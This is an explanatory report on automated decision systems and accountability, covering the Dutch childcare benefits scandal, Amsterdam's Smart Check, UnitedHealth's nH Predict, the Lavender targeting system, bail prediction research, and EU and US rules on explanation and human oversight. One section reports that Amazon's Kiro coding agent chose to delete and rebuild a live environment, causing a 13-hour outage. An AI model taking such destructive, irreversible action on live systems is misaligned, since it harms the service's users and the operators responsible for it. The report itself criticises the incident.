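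One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and those without it received higher scores. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because citizenship changed the score.

The model harmed families before an official decided whether they had committed fraud, because their payments were suspended as soon as it selected them. The official saw a high score but not the reasons for it. A missing signature or a late payment to the nursery was enough for the authorities to demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Low-income families owed the most, because the state had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs.

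The authorities then applied a fixed rule to parents labelled as fraudsters. If the parents owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments.

The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each, a total of at least €570 million. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair. Officials also discriminated without it. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

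Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the city's entry in a public register, the model learned from past applications, used 15 pieces of data and passed its results to an employee for checking. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, summarised by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that the city detected bias in early tests and revised the model. Some bias remained when the city piloted it on real applications from April to July 2023, including bias against women, and the city dropped the system. MIT Technology Review (2025) reports that it was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

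A correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants because the new applicants may differ from the old ones, and because a pilot includes few people from each group, which makes its results more subject to chance. Corrections can also shift errors from one group to another. If a city investigates the same number of people as before but flags fewer from one group, it must flag more from the others. Smart Check was a much better kind of failure than the other Dutch case, because the city looked for bias and stopped within months.

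### When a physician signs the denial

The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in stories reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

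Dolores Millam entered a Wisconsin nursing home in August 2020 with a broken leg and orders to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted end of her stay, although staff still needed a hoist to move her. She stayed for almost three months and owed nearly $40,000. Both the insurer and an outside reviewer rejected her appeals before a judge ordered full payment in November.

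Length of stay is also a questionable thing to predict. Ziad Obermeyer, whose study of a cost-based risk score is described earlier, told STAT that stays depend partly on family support and on what people can afford. Some of the six million patients may have left because their money ran out, and the tool would count these early departures as normal.

The most serious evidence is that managers used the estimates as targets for staff. Internal documents show that case managers were expected to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022. For 2023 the target was less than 1%, counted across all of a manager's patients. Ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay for 101 days in total. If one of them needed five extra days because of pneumonia, the other nine would have to leave a combined four days early. Former employees told STAT that they could lose their jobs for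 missing the target. One former employee whom the company dismissed had also missed paperwork deadlines.

The company answered that the target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to individual patients, and that supervisors looked more closely at the reasons when someone missed it. UnitedHealth Group told the court in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It said that case managers can approve care but not deny it, and that they use the tool to help decide when to review a patient but make the final decision on the date themselves.

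Even if that defence is accurate, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. If a case manager reviews a patient on the predicted day and has a target to meet, she has a reason to refer the case to a physician instead of extending the stay. The physician may then judge the case without seeing the estimate. The families of several patients are suing to obtain documents that can show whether this happened often.

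They claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records about the tool's purpose, staff incentives and internal oversight, but not its source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in a new manager and a new tool at the same time, so the rise does not show how much the tool contributed.

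The case has moved slowly. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, describes discovery as still in its early stages, with no fact depositions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry for proceedings held before Magistrate Judge Shannon G. Elkins* (2026) records the latest step, on 1 September, when she let the company add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. By 1 September, no court had decided whether the tool replaced physicians' judgment.

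### Choosing military targets

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender learned from data about known militants, scored Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those militants, and at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. The army had checked a sample and found about 10% of the identifications wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

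If those figures are right, roughly 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. One person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Nobody could examine the intelligence behind a name in 20 seconds, so the approval would add little beyond a check of the person's sex.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous, and outsiders cannot test either version without records of how long analysts spent reviewing each target and how often they rejected one.

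### An agent that deleted what it was meant to change

Software agents can diagnose a technical problem, choose a remedy and carry it out within minutes. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that the agent had decided to delete the environment and rebuild it.

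Amazon blamed user error. It said that Kiro normally asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. Amazon then required a second person to review such access.

Amazon is right that the access rights made the outage possible, but the agent's choice of a destructive remedy was also at fault. Deleting and rebuilding is reasonable for a test copy that nobody is using. It does far more harm on a live service, so the decision threshold there should be far higher. The damage was small because only one service in one region failed, but an agent with similar rights over a hospital's records could do much more.

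### How one mistake reaches thousands of people

A faulty rule in a program affects every similar case, not just those handled by one official who misunderstood something. Because the error is uniform, the organisation can correct every case together once it admits the mistake, as Australia did when it cancelled the debts, though it may take years to admit it.

Part of the reason is that these systems moved the burden of proof onto the people receiving benefits. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, Robodebt left recipients to prove that they did not owe a debt. Before the scheme, officials had seldom used income averaging, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Sending another notice costs an agency almost nothing, but the person who receives it may have to find payslips from years ago. Dutch parents had an even harder task because the authorities would not tell them which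 information was wrong or missing.

When few people overturn wrong decisions, the errors also stay hidden from the organisation. If an agency sends 1,000 notices, 900 of them wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly accused overturns theirs, the agency cancels 90 notices and leaves 910 standing. It may then believe that 91% of its notices were right, when only 10% were.

Winning an appeal did not necessarily stop a program, because the ruling settled only one person's case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in many decisions, yet Robodebt continued until 2019. In the Netherlands, four advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Staff at naviHealth complained in 2021 that the company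 was ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

That physician had the authority to disagree with the tool, as did the Dutch officials and the Michigan staff. But people tend to follow a machine's advice even under good conditions, and here the conditions made it hard to question. The Dutch officials received no reasons for the advice. A naviHealth case manager with 27 patients, or 40 in a busy week, told STAT that it was impossible to process them all properly.

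Organisations had a financial reason not to check automated decisions too closely. The Dutch authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for their detection methods, so they gained from every accusation, right or wrong. Australia expected large savings from Robodebt, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme refers to the "unreality" of those projections and counts the inquiries, the settlement and the cancelled debts among the costs.

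### Are unaided officials any better?

Defenders of automation reply that officials are also inconsistent and biased, and the Dutch search through Ghanaian applicants supports their argument. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known evidence. They used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to train a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released before trial. Under state law, this was the only risk judges were supposed to consider. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

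A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers made use of the fact that cases reach judges roughly at random and some judges release many more people than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because records showed how these people behaved. The program then chose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge would. If the remaining defendants missed court less often than those the stricter judge released, the program had chosen better.

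In simulations, the program could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing those failures. It could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. This suggests that the judges' errors came partly from inconsistency, since the second program applied their usual rule without the day-to-day variation.

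These results make it unreasonable to compare a program with a perfect official. But they come from a simulation, in which no judge ignored the program and nobody adapted to it. Judges may also have had aims that the researchers did not measure, such as keeping a parent at home or letting a defendant keep a job. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for some of these, but no dataset covers everything a judge may properly consider.

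The bail program also did a different task from MiDAS and Robodebt. It forecast an uncertain event, and the researchers could check its forecasts against what later happened. Robodebt estimated what someone had already earned in a particular fortnight, which a payslip could have shown. An inconsistent official with the payslip would have done better than a perfectly consistent program that divided annual income by 26. The bail evidence supports using well-tested forecasts, but it does not justify estimating facts that an organisation could look up.

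### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Calculating how often automated decision systems fail requires knowing how many exist and how all of them perform. Inquiries and lawsuits cover only the failures that people noticed. Suppose that 1,000 agencies use such systems and newspapers report scandals at 20 of them. The failure rate would be 2% if none of the others had serious problems, but 22% if another 200 were making mistakes that nobody had traced to the software.

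The bias can make automation look worse or better than it is. Systems that pay people correctly rarely make the news, but people harmed by these systems often lack the money or time for a lawsuit, and some never learn that software was involved. Smart Check's failure is unusually well documented because, as Rainforest Journalism Fund describes, Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

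Even the error rates within a single case are easy to misread. In Michigan, 93% of the fraud findings that the state reviewed were wrong, so the positive predictive value in those cases was about 7%. The share of all claimants whom MiDAS wrongly accused is a different figure, and calculating it would require the number of claims the system checked. STAT reports that most denials of nursing care are eventually overturned, but the federal records behind this cover only part of the appeals and none of the patients who gave up.

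If every organisation had to list its systems in a public register, such as the one where Amsterdam described Smart Check, the register could provide the missing total number of systems. Auditors could then pick systems at random, and random cases within each, including those nobody had complained about.

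## Who answers for a decision made with or by a machine?

A harmful decision raises separate questions about who deserves blame, who must pay for the damage, and who must explain and correct the decision. These are often different people. A lender that refuses a loan because a credit agency confused two customers may have acted in good faith, but it can still owe the applicant an explanation and a second look. A hospital usually has to pay for a nurse's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The Australian government cancelled the Robodebt debts in 2020, three years before a royal commission reported on who was at fault.

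### Is there a responsibility gap?

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, nobody may meet these conditions. A manufacturer that writes every rule can predict what its machine will do. But if the machine learns from data, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict how it will behave in a new situation, and Matthias thought it unjust to hold them responsible for that behaviour. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that, under traditional ideas of responsibility, nobody can be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

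Critics reply that the makers and buyers of an unpredictable machine know that it is unpredictable. Someone who lets a nervous dog loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which child it would bite. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients, monitor its results and switch it off. If the hospital does none of these things, it is answerable for the omission, even if nobody could have predicted which patient the model would miss.

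The worst known failures support Matthias's critics. MiDAS and Robodebt followed fixed rules, and anyone who had worked through one example with uneven earnings would have foreseen the false debts. Matthias's argument is stronger when a learned model fails even though everyone took proper care. Even then, the failure resembles a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but a compensation fund can still pay the victim.

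More often, many people each contribute a little to a failure. Suppose a vendor doesn't test its sepsis model on patients over 85 because the contract didn't ask for it. The hospital's buyers and the committee that sets the cut-off both assume the vendor did, so nobody is responsible for checking the model on those patients. The hospital could close this institutional gap by assigning one named person to confirm the tests, with the power to stop the launch.

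*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for keeping people responsible. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

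Robodebt failed the first condition because its averaging ignored when in the year people had earned their money. The Dutch officials could not satisfy the second because they saw a high risk score without any reasons, so they did not understand what they were approving. Neither condition requires a person to approve every case, and both can fail even when someone does.

The account is more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a system has none. It also does not specify whose reasons the system should track. A credit score could perfectly track a lender's wish to avoid losses while ignoring the applicant's wish for a fair hearing.

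### Blaming the nearest person

Even when many people share responsibility, the blame may fall on one of them. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open.

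In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not recognise her in time, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

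The Uber driver had neglected the one task she was there to do, so blaming her was justified. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency, a foreseeable result of asking someone to watch a machine that is nearly always right. Awad and colleagues found a similar imbalance in blame in experiments published in 2020. When a driver and an automated car shared control and both made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car.

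### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules an AI

Doctors who fear blame mostly fear being sued. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked roughly 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and whose patient was seriously harmed. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

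| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are wrong | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist received much less sympathy after overruling a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little protection, since the differences from the group without AI were small and could be due to chance. A radiologist who starts using AI may therefore take on a new legal risk without gaining much protection.

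The risk of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to defer to the machine. Suppose a needless follow-up test does a patient 1 unit of harm, and finding a bleed prevents 19 units. The decision threshold is 1/(1 + 19), so the radiologist should order the test if the chance of a bleed is above 5%. If she also fears that missing a bleed would lead to a lawsuit that does her 20 units of harm, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%. Patients with a 3% or 4% chance of a bleed then get a test that does them more harm than good on average. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary test, so she has no equal fear of ordering one.

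These jurors each read a short written case alone, without the expert witnesses or group discussion of a real trial. Even so, the results suggest that telling jurors how often an AI is wrong can reduce a doctor's extra liability. Learning that half of the AI's alerts were false removed all of the extra liability in the brain bleed case, though it made much less difference in the cancer case. A hospital that knows what share of its own AI alerts are correct can show a court why a careful doctor sometimes ignores one.

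An earlier experiment had less one-sided results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults cases in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, they judged doctors who rejected it and gave standard care no more favourably than doctors who followed it. So people seem to value both usual practice and the AI's advice, and a doctor is safest when the two agree. She is most exposed when she thinks both are wrong for a particular patient.

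The maker of the software can also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not a wrongly refused loan, for which an applicant has to rely on other laws.

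### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany applies for a loan of €8,000 to buy a car. The lender asks a credit agency for a score. The agency starts at 60 points, adds 10 for a steady salary, and deducts 8 for a recent change of address and 15 for an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. She scores 47, below the lender's cut-off of 50.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The word "solely" leaves many decisions outside the rule, and *Discrimination, artificial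 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars therefore doubt how effective a right to explanation can be.

If the lender's software refuses the woman by itself, Article 22 clearly applies. If an employee confirms the refusal, the lender can reply that a person made the decision. The agency can reply that it only supplied a number.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it would not know how the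 score was calculated. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes this as a broad reading of the word "decision".

Under the ruling, a lender's formal sign-off does not settle who made the decision, but the court gave no figure for how strongly the lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender whose employees read payslips and approve a third of low-scoring applicants would have a much better claim that its staff decide. In cases between these two, a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to show who decided, just as it was not for the nurse who followed all 400 sepsis banners. A court would also have to ask what else the employees looked at.

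### What counts as an explanation?

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the agency had used and how, in terms she could understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

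A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises the research on turning counterfactuals into "recourse", meaning steps the person can take to reverse the decision. Later work in that field requires the change to be achievable and to have a real causal effect. For example, telling a 58-year-old that she would have got the loan at 40 is accurate, but it doesn't give her recourse because she can't change her age.

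In the car loan example, several counterfactuals are true. The woman would have scored 62 without the unpaid debt and 55 without the change of address, and a higher salary might have earned her the three missing points. The lender could truthfully tell her only about the salary, and she might then spend a year looking for better-paid work when she could have had the mistake corrected in a week. To contest a decision, a person needs to see the facts the system used about her, as well as how she could get a better score.

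In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the court, wanted explanations to have two parts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the first as the weight of each factor across all decisions and the second as the reasons for the individual result. The woman needs the second part to find the wrong debt. The first would help her more if the problem were the agency's method, such as penalising everyone who had recently moved.

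Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has required national laws to give borrowers more protection than Article 22 does. If a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if an employee signed the decision, and they are probably the most useful ones she has for this loan.

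### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes credit scoring that denies people a loan among its examples. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and a deployer uses it. The agency would normally be the provider of the scoring system, and the lender would be a deployer.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). This includes helping overseers understand the system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means for a law to name a psychological tendency. They object that the duty falls mainly on providers, though the bias also depends on people's working conditions. For example, the agency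 can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how much time its employee has for each application.

Deployers have duties of their own. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, they must give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. (Whether such oversight catches errors is the subject of the next section.)

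Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to an explanation from the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* says that the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even if an employee weighed the score against other evidence. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. That is a fair description for fully automated refusals, but Article 86 adds more for decision support, where a person makes the decision, although the Consumer Credit Directive already provides much of the same protection for loans. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European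 consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

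| Rule | What it offers a refused applicant | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest a solely automated decision | In force |
| GDPR Article 15 | An explanation of how her data led to that decision | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation and a review if automated processing played a part | Due in national law since 20 November 2026 |
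| AI Act Article 14 | A scoring system that people are able to oversee | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26 | Competent overseers, logs and notice that AI was involved | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in the decision | In force on paper, but probably without effect yet |

The last row needs explaining. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amended timetable postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date did not change. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

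The exemption for older systems supports the same conclusion. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption applies to every scoring system now in use, so a lender has a strong argument that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 yet, and it might never owe one for a system that it leaves unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

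This exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. It covers whole models, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an old design. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies tempted to do this that a later design change would bring the system under the Act. Scoring models drift and need retraining, so few lenders could safely leave one unchanged for long, but a lawyer may still argue that retraining is not a design change.

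### Does a human reviewer take the decision outside the law?

Legislators elsewhere have also had to decide how to treat decisions in which a person took some part. If any human signature exempts a decision from the law, organisations have a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The table compares the main approaches.

| Law | Can a human reviewer take the decision outside it? |
|---|---|
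| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless the reviewer draws strongly on an automated score |
| EU AI Act | No, according to the Commission's draft guidelines |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, if the involvement is "meaningful" |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it and has authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, if the system materially influenced the decision |

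According to Legal 500, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid the high-risk classification. This is the sounder approach because people accept so much wrong advice even when they are free to reject it. The drawback is that a lender with thorough reviewers has to do the same paperwork as a careless lender.

The UK has moved away from a general ban. Its 2025 Act replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender could therefore refuse the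 car loan by software alone, and the applicant's protections would apply afterwards. This suits applicants who know their rights and have time to use them, but the benefits scandals showed that many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology was used, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, who must look at other relevant information as well as the machine's output. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so most bank loans fall outside these rules. Applicants for those loans would rely on the federal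 Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles them to the specific main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made it.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have made developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but requires notice that a system is in use, an explanation after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must also give deployers technical documentation. The right to correct data would matter most to the woman with someone else's debt on her file. People harmed by a biased method have no single wrong fact to correct, so the old law's duty of care would have mattered more to them.

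### When is clinical software a medical device?

In the United States, whether medical software is regulated as a device depends mainly on whether a clinician can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can demand evidence that they are safe before they go on sale. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing. Second, it must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use. Third, it must support a health professional's decision instead of advising patients directly. Fourth, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

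In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly and treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, saying that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency remains stricter about urgent decisions, in which a clinician may have no time for review.

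By these conditions, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's notes, suggests a drug, and shows the guideline and the relevant test results beside the suggestion can be exempt from the rules. A sepsis alert that requires action within minutes is much harder to exempt.

The fourth condition rests on the doubtful assumption that a doctor who can check the reasoning will not depend on it. Physicians often accepted an LLM's wrong answer when its sources seemed to support it. The condition is still worth having, because nobody can check advice that comes without reasons. But it establishes only that doctors can review the reasoning, and exempt software may reach thousands of them without the FDA seeing any evidence that they do.

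### The evidence needed to explain a decision

All these rights depend on someone being able to find out what happened. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, and different companies control the parts. A company's logs typically record what went into an AI service and what came out, but often omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and thresholds, and any later processing of the result. The vendor may have replaced the model by the time someone complains.

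In the car loan example, the lender may know only that the score was 47, and not know about the 15-point deduction. Its employee then can't see that a single debt caused the refusal, and wouldn't think to ask whether the debt is really the applicant's.

From December 2027, the amended Article 25 of the AI Act will require a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to share technical documents and known weaknesses. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

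But both duties are owed by one supplier to another. A lender that only uses the finished system gets instructions and logs, while Article 86 makes it responsible for explaining the decision. A vendor also does not have to hand over its documents if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A lender that builds a scoring tool on a general LLM despite such a clause takes on a provider's duties without a right to the vendor's help. Lenders therefore need to settle access to evidence in the contract before they buy.

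To reconstruct the refusal, an investigator would need records like these.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The applicant's data on the day, with the source of each item | Whether the debt was hers, and who supplied it |
| The version of the model and, for an LLM, the prompt and retrieved documents | What produced the score |
| The settings, the cut-off and who approved them | Why 47 points meant refusal |
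| The original output and any later adjustment | Whether the lender or agency changed the score |
| What the employee saw and opened, for how long, and what she changed | Whether a person judged the case |
| The reasons given to the applicant, and the result of any appeal | Whether the explanation matched the decision |

Organisations most often lack the fifth record. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, finds that companies asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart names the reviewer but cannot show that she reviewed anything. If the log shows that she confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, she had an average of 12 seconds for each, and the lender will struggle to argue that she did not draw strongly on the score. If her managers set that pace, the log is also evidence against blaming her for the system's mistakes.

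Keeping the original output is especially important with LLMs, which can give different answers to the same question. Running the case again a year later may produce an approval, which would not show what happened the first time. The lender also should not ask an LLM to write the explanation afterwards from the score and the application, because the result would probably be plausible but would still be a guess about the reasons.

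Detailed records hold sensitive data, and employers can use a log of every click to monitor staff. Privacy law also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is nevertheless short for disputes like these. Michigan's program issued accusations over claims up to six years old, and the families suing UnitedHealth were still seeking internal records in 2026. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full record until the time limit for a legal claim has passed, and to restrict who can open it.

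Before signing a contract, a lender can easily check whether its records are good enough by picking a few of the vendor's past decisions at random and asking the vendor to reconstruct each one, from the data as it stood that day to the final score. If the vendor cannot do this for a few cases it had time to prepare, the lender will not be able to do it for an applicant who complains a year later.

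## What makes human oversight work?

Many laws let a government use a risky algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies, more than half of them laws or bills, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made by a machine alone, and others leave a person discretion over the outcome. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs the other evidence.

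Green finds that most research contradicts an assumption behind all three approaches, that people can recognise bad output and correct it. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

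A safeguard that doesn't work can still make a doubtful system look acceptable, and it moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, if they also saw a list of warnings about it and used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support decisions that judges would have made anyway, there is no reason to use it.

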